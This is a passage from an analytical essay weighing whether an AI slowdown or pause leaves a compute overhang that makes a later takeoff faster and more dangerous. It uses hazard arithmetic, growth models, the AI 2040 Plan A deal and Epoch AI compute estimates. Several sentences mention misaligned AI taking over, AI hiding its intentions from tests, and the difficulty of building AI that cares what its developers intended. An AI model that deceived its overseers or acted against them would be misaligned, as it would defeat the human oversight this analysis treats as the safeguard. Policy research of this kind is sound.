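A shorter slowdown is less likely to break down. If a breakdown is equally likely each year, a 50% chance over ten years means about 7% a year, 13% over two years and 29% over five. An early breakdown would also speed up takeoff less, because less compute would have accumulated. At 2.5-fold annual growth, compute reaches about 100 times its original level after five years, so a breakdown then would make takeoff 10 to 25 times faster, compared with 2.5 to 3.6 times after two years. The 50% also includes deals that weaken without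 collapsing, which might release the accumulated compute slowly.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* quotes a similar figure of roughly 48% from the plan's own analysis and argues that the underlying problem is political. Inspectors can establish whether a country is keeping a promise, but they can't make it want to keep doing so as technology, leaders and relative power change. Plan A might be unacceptable in Washington because it would let Chinese companies catch up, but a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

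Disputes could also break a deal that both sides still wanted. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan describes in detail how each government would see and threaten the other's compute, but gives them almost no procedure for deciding together which uses to allow. Without one, an ordinary disagreement about a new training method could put the deal at risk.

Covert projects have the opposite problem, because secrecy leaves them with few chips. Plan A assumes a covert project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of the roughly 100 million that the open projects use for research. At a research elasticity of 0.5, the covert project would work at about 7% of the speed of a full-scale effort, and at 0.7, about 2.5%. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, takes the optimistic view that a project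 running on smuggled chips could not keep pace.

The 20% estimate is higher than those speeds would suggest, partly because covert projects can also copy other projects' work. The same author estimates that if the countries made all training code and algorithms public, as Plan A prefers, about 38% of capability progress would leak in a form a covert project could use. Strict secrecy would reduce this to about 7%, but outside researchers could then no longer check the laboratories' work. A covert project can also keep working for years while the open ones make no progress.

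A sudden algorithmic discovery could undermine a deal to slow AI. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant asked what would hold a deal together once both governments knew an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Each could use it in secret on a small number of chips. Counting chips works as a safeguard only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them, so an algorithmic overhang makes a secret breach easier even if every chip is accounted for.

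### Would a successful pause end too early?

Some supporters of a pause reject the overhang argument. They argue that a pause has failed if it ends with a dangerous jump. In their view, a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and nobody would lift it until there was a consensus that AI could be developed safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a similar idea as a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until it can be developed safely.

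Defining success this way doesn't answer the objection, because a government can choose to attempt a pause but can't guarantee that it will succeed. If half of such attempts break down within ten years, that risk of failure counts against the policy, just as the chance of success counts in its favour. Supporters also accept that the world might agree to lift a pause and take the risk before the safety problem is solved.

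The part of the reply about chips and algorithms is stronger. If a pause stops both from improving, little overhang builds up, however the pause ends. This removes the second premise of the overhang argument, so the reply need not assume that the third will never come true. But the point applies only to pauses that include such limits. Plan A calls for continuing to build compute and relies on arrangements to destroy or disable it if the deal collapses.

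Waiting for safety doesn't remove a stock that has already built up, either. Researchers might learn to control AI that improves at the normal pace and still be unable to control it when it improves ten times as fast. A pause that requires proof of safety could also be extended again and again, as the German moratorium was, because it is hard to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions. Governments that fear a jump from the overhang may also hesitate to lift the limits, or may lift them very slowly. That would make a sudden lapse less likely for a while, but it would give the stock longer to grow.

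A very long ban also becomes harder to enforce. The price of computation has historically halved every two to three years. Even if an international ban on chip production made hardware ten times as expensive, technical progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. After that, more and more groups could afford to break the ban in secret.

Plan A draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that treaties can't last forever, noting that the START system of nuclear limits fell apart after about thirty years, so it is better to restart AI development deliberately while the deal still works than in a chaotic race after it collapses. This seems right as long as the deal is likely to decay. But it means restarting with whatever safety research has achieved by then. The two countries would also have to agree on the terms of the restart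 well before the date, and the parties to New START failed to agree in time on what would follow their treaty.

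## Weigh faster progress later against what the delay buys

A slowdown can leave an overhang and still reduce risk overall if people use the extra time to make AI safer. So the argument against slowing down depends on its last two premises, that progress is more dangerous when it comes quickly and that this extra danger outweighs the benefit of the delay. Both are claims about amounts, so we need a way to add up danger over time.

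### Danger per month and danger per step

The risk of an AI catastrophe comes partly from having powerful AI and partly from building more powerful AI. State hazard is the risk per month of having AI at a given capability level. A deployed model might act against its developers' intentions on any day, so this risk adds up for as long as the model is in use. Step hazard is the one-time risk of each move to a higher capability level, which means training a model whose behaviour nobody has seen yet.

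Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks, which accumulate over time, from step risks, which come from a particular transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk, since the danger accumulates every year. Its example of a step risk is the creation of the first superintelligence, after which total risk would probably stop rising, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the AI could prevent others.

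Hazards are easier to work with than probabilities because we can add them. Their sum over time is the cumulative hazard, H. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), here 11.3%, which is a little less than 12% because a catastrophe can happen only once. A 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.386.

Suppose, with invented figures, that takeoff passes through ten capability levels, each lasting two months. State hazard is 0.01 a month, and each step to a new level adds 0.03. The cumulative hazard H is then 0.2 from the months plus 0.3 from the steps, or 0.5, which gives a 39% probability of catastrophe. If takeoff is twice as fast, the months add only 0.1 but the steps still add 0.3, so the probability falls to 33%.

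On these assumptions, a faster takeoff is slightly safer. An overhang makes things worse only if steps become riskier when developers take them faster, or if the rush prevents safety research that would have made them less risky.

### A pause that teaches nothing can still lower risk

Gan shows that a pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything from it. In Gan's scenario, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. State and step hazard contribute equally to the risk. Three quarters of the risk comes in the last three months, after capability has passed the halfway point.

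Suppose the developer stops for 12 months at the start, and safety research achieves nothing in that time. The existing model is not very dangerous yet, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so the wait adds 0.0282 to H. The developer's compute quadruples during the wait, which doubles its research speed when it resumes. The rest of takeoff then lasts about 11 months instead of 18, so the developer spends less time at the dangerous levels near the end, which lowers H by 0.201. Step hazard stays the same, because the developer still takes every step.

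H falls by 0.173 in total, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points, from 75% to 70.3%. All of this benefit comes from the overhang, because without the extra compute the pause would have raised H by 0.0282.

A pause helps only if it starts early, because a later one holds the world at a more dangerous level while the developer waits. Pauses that start after month 12.8 raise the risk, and one that starts in month 15 raises it by 7.7 points.

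Going slowly throughout has the opposite effect from an early stop. In another of Gan's cases, the developer cuts capabilities research from 50% of its compute to 7.7%, and takeoff lasts 30 months. If safety research still achieves nothing, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones.

Gan acknowledges that the inputs are judgments, mostly from the AI Futures Project. The even split between state and step hazard is also an assumption. Other forecasters put the overall risk much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. If the default risk were 10% and every hazard shrank in proportion, the same early pause would reduce it to about 8.8%.

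Compute in the scenario also grows fourfold a year, faster than chip sales have grown recently. We repeated the calculation with 2.5-fold growth, keeping the 18 months and the 75%, and the benefit fell from 4.72 points to about 3.6. Gan's own figure for a 36-month takeoff is 2.3 points. The size of the effect is uncertain, but an early pause lowers risk in all these cases.

### When steps get riskier with speed

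All these cases assume that step hazard per month is proportional to speed. If a developer moves twice as fast, it runs twice the risk each month for half as many months, so the total risk incurred between one level and another doesn't change. Gan points out that if the hazard rose faster than speed, catching up quickly after a pause could add risk, and identifies this as the overhang worry.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) analyse the general case in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Suppose step hazard per month grows as speed to the power b. The time needed for a fixed gain in capability is inversely proportional to speed. The total step hazard for that gain is the monthly hazard multiplied by the number of months, so it grows as speed to the power b − 1.

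The next table applies this to the two-year slowdown from the earlier examples, which makes takeoff 2.5 times faster if the research elasticity is 0.5 and 3.6 times faster if it is 0.7.

| b | Total step hazard at 2.5 times the speed | At 3.6 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 times as large | 0.53 |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1.58 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

The b = 1 case is like Russian roulette, where waiting longer between pulls of the trigger doesn't change the danger of each pull. The economist Charles Jones has made the same comparison for risky technology in general, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that his models imply b = 1.

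b is probably higher for AI. At normal speed, a developer can watch how one model behaves for several months before training the next. At 2.5 times that speed, the developer may start training the next model before the first has shown problems worth learning from. Adding chips also doesn't add people who can investigate strange results.

Safeguards that cover everything at once would lower b. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which protects against one risky biology experiment or ten at the same cost. Every laboratory needs its own safety equipment, however. Similarly, in AI, a system that monitors all of a company's data centres would cover several new models at once, but someone has to test each model separately. We know of no measurement of b, but we guess it lies between 1 and 2 for a takeoff that lasts months.

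Policy could also weaken the link between speed and danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a government chooses how much consumption to give up for safety, and it gives up more when faster progress raises the danger. Once the government has begun giving up consumption, a brief acceleration reduces total risk as long as b is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly safety policy reduces the hazard and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If β is 1.5 and γ is 2, the threshold is 2.5, so a brief acceleration would reduce total risk even with b = 2.

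This result gives little reason to think a jump after a slowdown would be safe, because the government in the model always chooses the best policy and adjusts immediately. A real government would need to notice that takeoff had sped up, agree on a response and enforce it, all within a few months. The model also assumes that one safety effort protects against every risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this overstates the advantage of taking several risks together.

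### What growth models can say about a pause

Some readers have nevertheless taken the paper as an argument against pausing. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) concludes from it that slowing technology usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely, and that a pause only prolongs our exposure to existing dangers.

A later version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) supports part of this, finding that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Permanent stagnation is safe only if the world is already perfectly safe. If a society stopped all progress while nuclear weapons existed, it would face the same yearly risk for ever, and a catastrophe would eventually happen.

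But a passage that 2PM quotes from the later version makes an exception for the case that matters here, in which the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Faster growth then increases the risk of the transition. The best speed is still above zero, but faster is no longer always safer.

The main result also concerns speeding up all technology together, including protective technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple counterexample in which advancing technology makes the world more dangerous, while separate safety measures reduce the danger over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technological progress. If technology advances slowly enough, the yearly risk shrinks fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of surviving for ever, but if it advances too fast, the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. An AI slowdown is meant for something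 close to this situation, since it holds back capabilities while safety research and lawmaking continue.

A delay leaves us exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI might remove, such as pandemics and nuclear war. In one worked example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present risk from all human activity at 0.1% a year. At that rate, a two-year delay adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk, which is small compared with the effects of AI risk in Gan's scenario. This added risk would matter much more to someone who thinks AI risk is tiny or who expects a long delay.

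### How much safety research would make up for the jump

In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces every later hazard by the same proportion. At the scenario's rate of 0.086 a month, each month of research cuts all later hazard by 8.3%, and twelve months cut it by 64%.

That rate is also a judgment, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The AI Futures Project estimated that a system of outside safety assessments would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause during which compute stands still, and solved for the monthly rate that would produce the same reduction.

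We can use this rate to estimate how much research would cancel the effect of a jump. At 2.5 times the speed, if b = 1.5, total step hazard is 1.58 times as large, and offsetting this increase takes ln(1.58) / 0.086, or about 5 months of research. If b = 2, the hazard is 2.5 times as large and offsetting it takes about 11 months.

The slowdown in this example lasts 24 months, so it is a net benefit as long as at least 22% (for b = 1.5) or 44% (for b = 2) of what people learn still applies to the more powerful models that follow. This is only an illustration, and it covers only step hazard.

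A longer slowdown doesn't change these percentages, as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. Each extra month increases speed by the same proportion, and each month of research reduces hazard by the same proportion. The result depends on which effect is larger. The next table shows the share of safety research that has to carry over.

| Growth of compute | Research elasticity | b = 1.5 | b = 2 |
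|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.5 | 22% | 44% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.7 | 31% | 62% |
| Fivefold a year | 0.5 | 39% | 78% |
| Fivefold a year | 0.7 | 55% | 109% |

In the bottom right corner, safety research can't keep up with the growing overhang even if every result carries over. Forethought bases its criticism of Plan A on fivefold growth and an elasticity of 0.7, at least for the early 2030s. At the growth rate of recent chip sales, the required shares are much lower.

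How the developer uses its chips during the slowdown matters about as much as how fast they accumulate. In Gan's scenario, safety research normally gets 5% of the developer's compute. If the developer moves all of its capabilities compute into safety research, knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast, and the 44% in the first row falls to about 21%. If it uses all its compute to serve customers instead, people still learn from watching the deployed models, but at half the usual rate, and the 44% rises to 89%. If safety research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, every figure in the table doubles.

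State hazard is a reason to favour the delay, because a takeoff at 2.5 times the speed spends less time at each level and so has only 40% of the usual state hazard. If state and step hazard are equal to begin with, as in the scenario, the total is about 0.7 times the original for b = 1, almost unchanged for b = 1.5 and 1.45 times the original for b = 2. For b = 2, about 4 months of useful research would be enough, instead of 11. Waiting also adds some state hazard, but very little if the wait starts before the models are dangerous.

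We conclude that a two-year delay probably improves safety more than the faster takeoff reduces it, provided that people use the delay for safety research and that a fair part of the research applies to later models. We know least about the second condition.

### Whether early research still applies later

Research on today's models might not help with much stronger ones. A method that detects clumsy deception could fail on a model that deceives well. But general tools for inspecting a model's internal workings might only need adapting.

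Gan tests how much this matters for the timing of a 12-month pause during takeoff, in which the developer moves capabilities compute into safety research. The developer then resumes at its original pace, so these cases contain no jump. The four cases vary whether half of the knowledge is lost by the time AI reaches its final level and whether the productivity of safety research triples as the models improve.

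| Productivity of safety research at the end of takeoff | Knowledge that survives | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if it starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

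Waiting to pause helps noticeably only in the last case, where early research is both less productive and less durable. Even then, pausing immediately achieves most of the possible benefit. Losing half of the knowledge makes the outcome about 15 points worse, a much larger effect than starting the pause in the wrong month.

Month 0 in these figures is the point at which AI can fully automate software engineering. A pause today would come earlier, and its results would have to still hold at month 0, after further gains in capability. So we can't tell from the table whether a pause now is better than one at the start of takeoff. The table does suggest that a pause needn't wait until the models are close to their most dangerous level.

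### When time is worth most

In Gan's model, the value of one more month of delay is

(rate of learning × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

At the start of takeoff, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117 of cumulative hazard saved. The value falls during takeoff because there is less remaining danger for new knowledge to prevent and the current model is more dangerous to live with. It turns negative at month 15.9.

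People who favour reaching AGI early with a slow takeoff expect the rate of learning to rise steeply instead, because safety researchers might do most of their useful work once they can experiment on very powerful systems. They add that governments tend to regulate in response to events. They accept that a long wait followed by an equally slow takeoff would be better still, but doubt we could get it, partly because of the overhang.

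Their argument depends on how much a delay shortens takeoff. By the earlier estimates, a two-year pause just before takeoff would shorten a 12-month takeoff to between 4.2 and 5.5 months. We would gain 24 months before takeoff and lose 6.5 to 7.8 months during it. The pause would do more harm than good only if a month during takeoff is worth more than about three to four times a month just before it.

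If takeoff would otherwise last three years, the same pause shortens it by 16 to 18 months, and the trade is bad once a month of takeoff is worth about one and a half times as much as a month gained now. One reader of the original argument guessed that gaining six months now would mean losing three later, which puts the threshold at two. The case for protecting takeoff time is therefore strongest for people who expect a fairly slow takeoff.

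MIRI researchers reject this trade. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that alignment research needs serial effort, in which each step depends on the results of the one before. Adding people or chips doesn't shorten this work much, so years before takeoff are valuable in themselves. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and nobody knows how to grow one that reliably cares about what its developers intended. The researchers see no reason why growing more systems sooner would solve that problem.

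They also doubt that using up the spare hardware would keep progress gradual. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might still discover much better algorithms and chip designs, and thousands of fast, smarter-than-human AIs could follow soon afterwards. A data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, so efficiency has a lot of room to improve.

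Gan's model partly accounts for work that must be done in sequence, since giving safety research 20 times as much compute makes it only 2.74 times as fast. Automated researchers could shorten some sequences by thinking faster than people, but they would still have to wait for training runs and for humans to check their conclusions. If much of safety research involves such waits, a takeoff 2.5 times as fast prevents more of it than extra chips can replace. That makes fast takeoffs worse, but it also makes the years before takeoff more valuable. Those years are useful only if there are problems people can make progress on with weaker models, and the two sides disagree about how many there are.

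Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers timing from a person-affecting view, based on the interests of people who are already alive. They will all die fairly soon without a great medical advance, which superintelligence might provide. Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many settings of Bostrom's model, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This fits the view that safety research is most productive once the powerful system exists.

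A rough calculation shows how much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile on this view. About 0.75% of the people alive die each year. If a successful superintelligence would save everyone who lived to see it, a year's delay would save as many people as it lost, in expectation, if it reduced the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9.3%, or from 75% to 74.8%. Gan's early pause easily meets that threshold even when nobody learns anything from it. The calculation leaves out discounting and differences in quality of life, both of which Bostrom models. Still, it suggests that even someone who cares only about people now alive should accept a delay that greatly improves safety.

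Bostrom also lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. But *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't try to find the timing that minimises the risk of catastrophe. In the accompanying post, Bostrom explains that he left out this part of the analysis for length, and that judging the best timing overall would require considering other factors too. Critics have still objected strongly to the paper's conclusion. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerating AI in the present circumstances abhorrent. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65, so he too is thinking partly of people now alive.

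### How dangerous AI is without a slowdown

People who agree about everything so far can still reach opposite conclusions if they estimate the risk without a slowdown differently. Forethought gives two examples. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. If extinction risk is 10% because a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion, a large stock of chips could cause one and raise the risk dramatically.

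Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a change in hazard barely moves a probability that is already close to 100%. If a jump multiplied cumulative hazard by 2.5, a 10% probability of catastrophe would become 23% and a 75% probability would become 97%, but a 99% probability would rise by less than one point. Small benefits shrink for the same reason. In a version of Gan's scenario where the default risk is 99.6%, the 12-month pause in which nobody learns anything lowers the risk by only 0.46 points.

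This arithmetic changes the size of the effect but can't reverse it. If the jump makes every hazard 2.5 times as large and safety research then cuts each one to a third of that size, the delay helps at any level of default risk. It would do harm only if the slowdown created a kind of danger absent from the default path, as in Forethought's second example.

The next table shows how this could work, using invented probabilities. The last column gives the chance of a sudden end above which the slowdown does more harm than good.

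| Risk with no slowdown | Risk if the slowdown ends gradually | Risk if it ends suddenly | Chance of a sudden end at which the slowdown stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 75% | 40% | 95% | 64% |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 11% |

The earlier estimate for Plan A implied about a 13% chance that a slowdown breaks down within two years. With that chance of breakdown, the slowdown clearly helps in the first two rows but slightly raises the overall risk in the last, from 10% to about 10.9%. A slowdown can lower a 10% risk by at most 10 percentage points, but it could raise it by far more.

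That may explain why people who think AI will almost certainly kill us tend to dismiss the overhang, while some more optimistic people take it seriously. But a low estimate of default risk doesn't by itself make the overhang decisive. The result in the last row depends on a sudden end making AI five times as dangerous as it would have been without a slowdown. If the risk after a sudden end were 20% instead of 50%, the slowdown would be worthwhile unless the chance of a sudden end exceeded one in three.

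## Test whether accelerating would reduce the overhang

Even if a particular slowdown would do more harm than good, speeding up isn't necessarily better, because keeping the present pace might be safer than either. Anyone arguing for acceleration has to show that it would leave fewer unused chips and methods at the start of takeoff than the present pace would, and that the reduction is worth the lost time.

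Acceleration would slow takeoff only if it relieved some shortages and left in place the one that would hold takeoff back. Bringing all progress forward together wouldn't do this. One participant in an online argument about building more chip factories imagined a century of technical progress happening overnight, in which case powerful AI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last about a day. Freezing chips and research together would delay takeoff without changing its speed.

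### The case for going faster

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is still the fullest version of the case. In it, Hadshar and Lintz tried in 2023 to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning, which neither fully believed. They give two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if it comes early.

One reason is that coordination seemed easier in 2023 than it would be later. There were only a handful of frontier developers, all of them Western, and most took the risks seriously. They also needed so much compute that they were easy to identify. The other reason is that the compute overhang was plausibly "low now relative to later". Chip technology might later improve sharply, or investors might suddenly provide far more money.

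Hadshar and Lintz conclude that a leading developer might be wise to use up all the overhang, even though powerful AI would then arrive sooner. This makes most sense if it brings AI forward only a little, or makes takeoff much longer. Developers could then use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. The plan works only if developers slow down together once tests reveal dangerous abilities, and if safety research is much easier to check than to do.

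The condition about coordination is harder to meet now that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, because an agreement would have to cover more developers. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic now support slowing down, which makes an agreement easier to reach.

Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe. Research on making AI do what people intend depends on experiments with real models, and a pause in 2023 would have limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. According to Belrose, researchers had no general system to study before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and the mostly theoretical work they produced helped very little.

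A pause would also create a hardware overhang. The computing power a dollar buys had been doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after a twenty-year one. Belrose accepts that lifting the pause gradually would help, but expects politics to make the end hasty or haphazard. During the pause, research would move underground or to countries with looser safety rules.

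The 16-fold figure is far too low for a worldwide pause, because it accounts for chips getting cheaper but not for people buying more of them. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the world's AI compute grows 16-fold in about three years. But Belrose assumes that only some countries would pause. Developers elsewhere would keep using the new chips, so the world would have less unused hardware than the calculation suggests.

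Belrose also expects existing models to improve during a pause, because cheaper hardware would let them run longer on each problem. One reader replied that this makes the overhang smaller, since people would get those gains gradually if they ran existing models on the better hardware as it arrived.

The point about experiments is stronger, although a slowdown today would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4. But none of this is a reason to go faster than the present pace. In replies to readers, Belrose put the risk of a catastrophe from failed alignment at 1% to 2% and worried more that a government powerful enough to enforce a global pause would become a permanent tyranny. Someone who thinks the risk is that low would see little benefit in a pause, but could still think the present pace is fast enough.

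### Four ways to go faster

A developer can train larger models by giving training a larger share of the chips that already exist. This leaves less room for a sudden jump in the size of training runs. But when a training run ends, the same chips can run copies of the new model or test ideas it generates. Takeoff becomes slower only if the larger run makes it start earlier, when the world has fewer chips.

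Building more chips adds directly to the stock of compute. To compare this with using more of the existing stock, suppose that the largest training run uses 1 of the 10 units of compute that developers could quickly gather, and that both the run and the stock grow 2.5-fold a year. In one case, developers raise the largest run's share of the stock from 10% to 25%. In the other, new factories make the stock 2.5 times as large at every date, and the largest run's share stays at 10%.

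The result depends on whether takeoff requires a training run of 15.6 units, which developers would reach in year 3 at the present pace, or a discovery that comes in year 3 regardless of how many chips there are. The ranges in the table come from using research elasticities of 0.5 and 0.7, and they assume that compute keeps growing during takeoff.

| | Takeoff waits for a larger run | Takeoff waits for a discovery |
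|---|---|---|
| Present pace | Starts in year 3 with 156 units, lasts 12 months | Starts in year 3 with 156 units, lasts 12 months |
| Larger share for training | Starts in year 2 with 62.5 units, lasts 17 to 19 months | Starts in year 3 with 156 units, lasts 12 months |
| More chips | Starts in year 2 with 156 units, lasts 12 months | Starts in year 3 with 391 units, lasts 7 to 8 months |

In this example, giving training a larger share slows takeoff or doesn't change its speed, while building more chips speeds it up or has no effect. Even in the favourable case, takeoff starts 12 months earlier and lasts only 5 to 7 months longer, so we lose about two months before takeoff for each month we gain during it. Raising training's share also has a limit, because it can't go above 100%.

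*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* similarly concludes that increasing investment can greatly raise the maximum speed of takeoff if powerful AI is close, because developers can run more AI researchers from the start. It also suggests that developers can reduce one overhang only by increasing others.

Faster work on algorithms has mixed effects. Applying known methods to frontier models reduces the algorithmic overhang, but a method that triples efficiency also triples what every existing chip can do. If takeoff starts at a certain amount of effective compute, the tripling brings it forward by about 1.2 years, to a time when the world has a third as many chips as it would have had at the later date. If the models also need only a third as much compute to run, there can be as many AI researchers as before, but they have fewer chips for experiments, so takeoff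 is probably somewhat slower.

If takeoff depends on an algorithmic discovery, making that discovery sooner means fewer chips will be available to use it. This is the best argument for speeding up research on algorithms. The danger is that a single improvement could be large enough to cause a jump in capabilities on existing chips.

Under the same model, better scaffolding is safer than some other improvements in this respect. Scaffolding is the software around an AI system that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. It gets more out of the system by using more compute per run. In the earlier example, the cluster that trained GPT-4 could run 1,250 copies of it. If each copy needed ten times as much compute to do useful research, the cluster could run only 125, and takeoff would start more slowly.

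The remaining way to accelerate is to release models earlier. Hadshar and Lintz expect earlier releases to show researchers how models behave in practice and to give governments and the public time to adapt. They add that if one developer holds a model back, another will probably release something similar later, and the public will then see a bigger jump.

But customers also pay for more chips and more research. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By October the company planned to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Early release may therefore make society better prepared for takeoff while adding to the hardware that speeds it up.

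### How much spare compute is left

The argument for using up spare compute was more persuasive when frontier developers used little of the existing compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five largest American developers used in December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The shares below assume that about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating worldwide, which is Epoch AI's estimate if chips enter service three months after sale.

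| Developer | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

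The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the total. If chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were running and the share was 51%. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so the estimates rely on electricity use, spending and some guesswork. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because it is hard to tell how much of their compute goes to their AI laboratories rather than to products such as advertising.

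If these five developers took over every other AI chip in the world, they would have 2.6 times as much compute, about the same increase as one year of growth in the world's stock at the present rate. They also couldn't take over all those chips quickly, because other companies use them to run their own models, recommend posts and adverts, and do research in fields such as biology and robotics.

The largest developers are already using up this room without a policy of acceleration. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the world's stock grew roughly 11-fold at the 3.3-fold yearly rate given earlier. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total, and hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry produced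 chips.

Much of this compute already goes to research. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, so about 60% went to research and development. In the first half of 2026, its compute bill was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

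A developer that splits its compute evenly between research and customers could double its research compute by no longer serving customers. At the elasticities used above, its research would then go 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. If customers used only a third of its compute, research would go 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Waiting a year for new chips, at the present growth rate, would make research 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast.

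We know of no direct measurement of how fast developers could move chips from serving customers to research. The speed probably depends on the kind of research. Coding agents run much as customer-facing models do, so a developer might redirect chips to them within days. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

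A large training run is harder to set up because it needs many closely connected chips, and we guess that moving them takes weeks or months. Contracts can also be an obstacle. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run some OpenAI and Anthropic models for their own customers, on chips the two developers don't control. Epoch AI estimates that counting these chips would add about 25% to each developer's total. But one developer can rent a whole data centre from another. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor.

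A developer could also do a much larger training run by diverting compute from other uses in its own data centres. If OpenAI's final training runs still took a tenth of its research compute in 2025, as in 2024, they used about 5% of all its compute for the year. A run that used its entire fleet for three months would take 25%, about five times as much as all those final runs combined. OpenAI would have to stop its experiments and stop serving customers, so this is more plausible in an emergency than as a way to smooth progress.

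By these figures, whether the overhang is lower now than it will be later depends on how it is measured. Fewer chips are available for takeoff now, since the stock keeps growing. But developers could gain proportionally more today by taking over other people's chips than they could later if their share keeps rising. Hadshar and Lintz allowed for this in a footnote, saying that their condition might fail if the race intensified.

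Spending more on training is also more likely now to cause more chips to be built. Epoch AI reports that supply was tight in early 2026 and that chip rental prices had risen by about 30%. A developer that wants a larger run has to outbid other users, and higher prices encourage manufacturers and cloud companies to expand. In 2023, a developer could take a larger share of the existing chips with less effect on the total. Extra spending today is closer to the last row of the numerical example, where acceleration doesn't slow takeoff at all.

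### When acceleration would reduce risk

Accelerating is most likely to help if takeoff requires a larger training run that developers can do on existing chips, and if their spending doesn't lead to many more chips being made. Faster research on algorithms could also help by producing a necessary discovery sooner, when there is less hardware. In either case, the benefit would depend on people using the slower takeoff well.

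If extra investment buys new chips and training runs grow in proportion, the same takeoff happens sooner. If takeoff depends on a discovery that hasn't been made yet, the extra chips make takeoff faster when it comes. Acceleration also doesn't help much if takeoff would be fast on any plausible number of chips. One reader of Hadshar and Lintz objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology.

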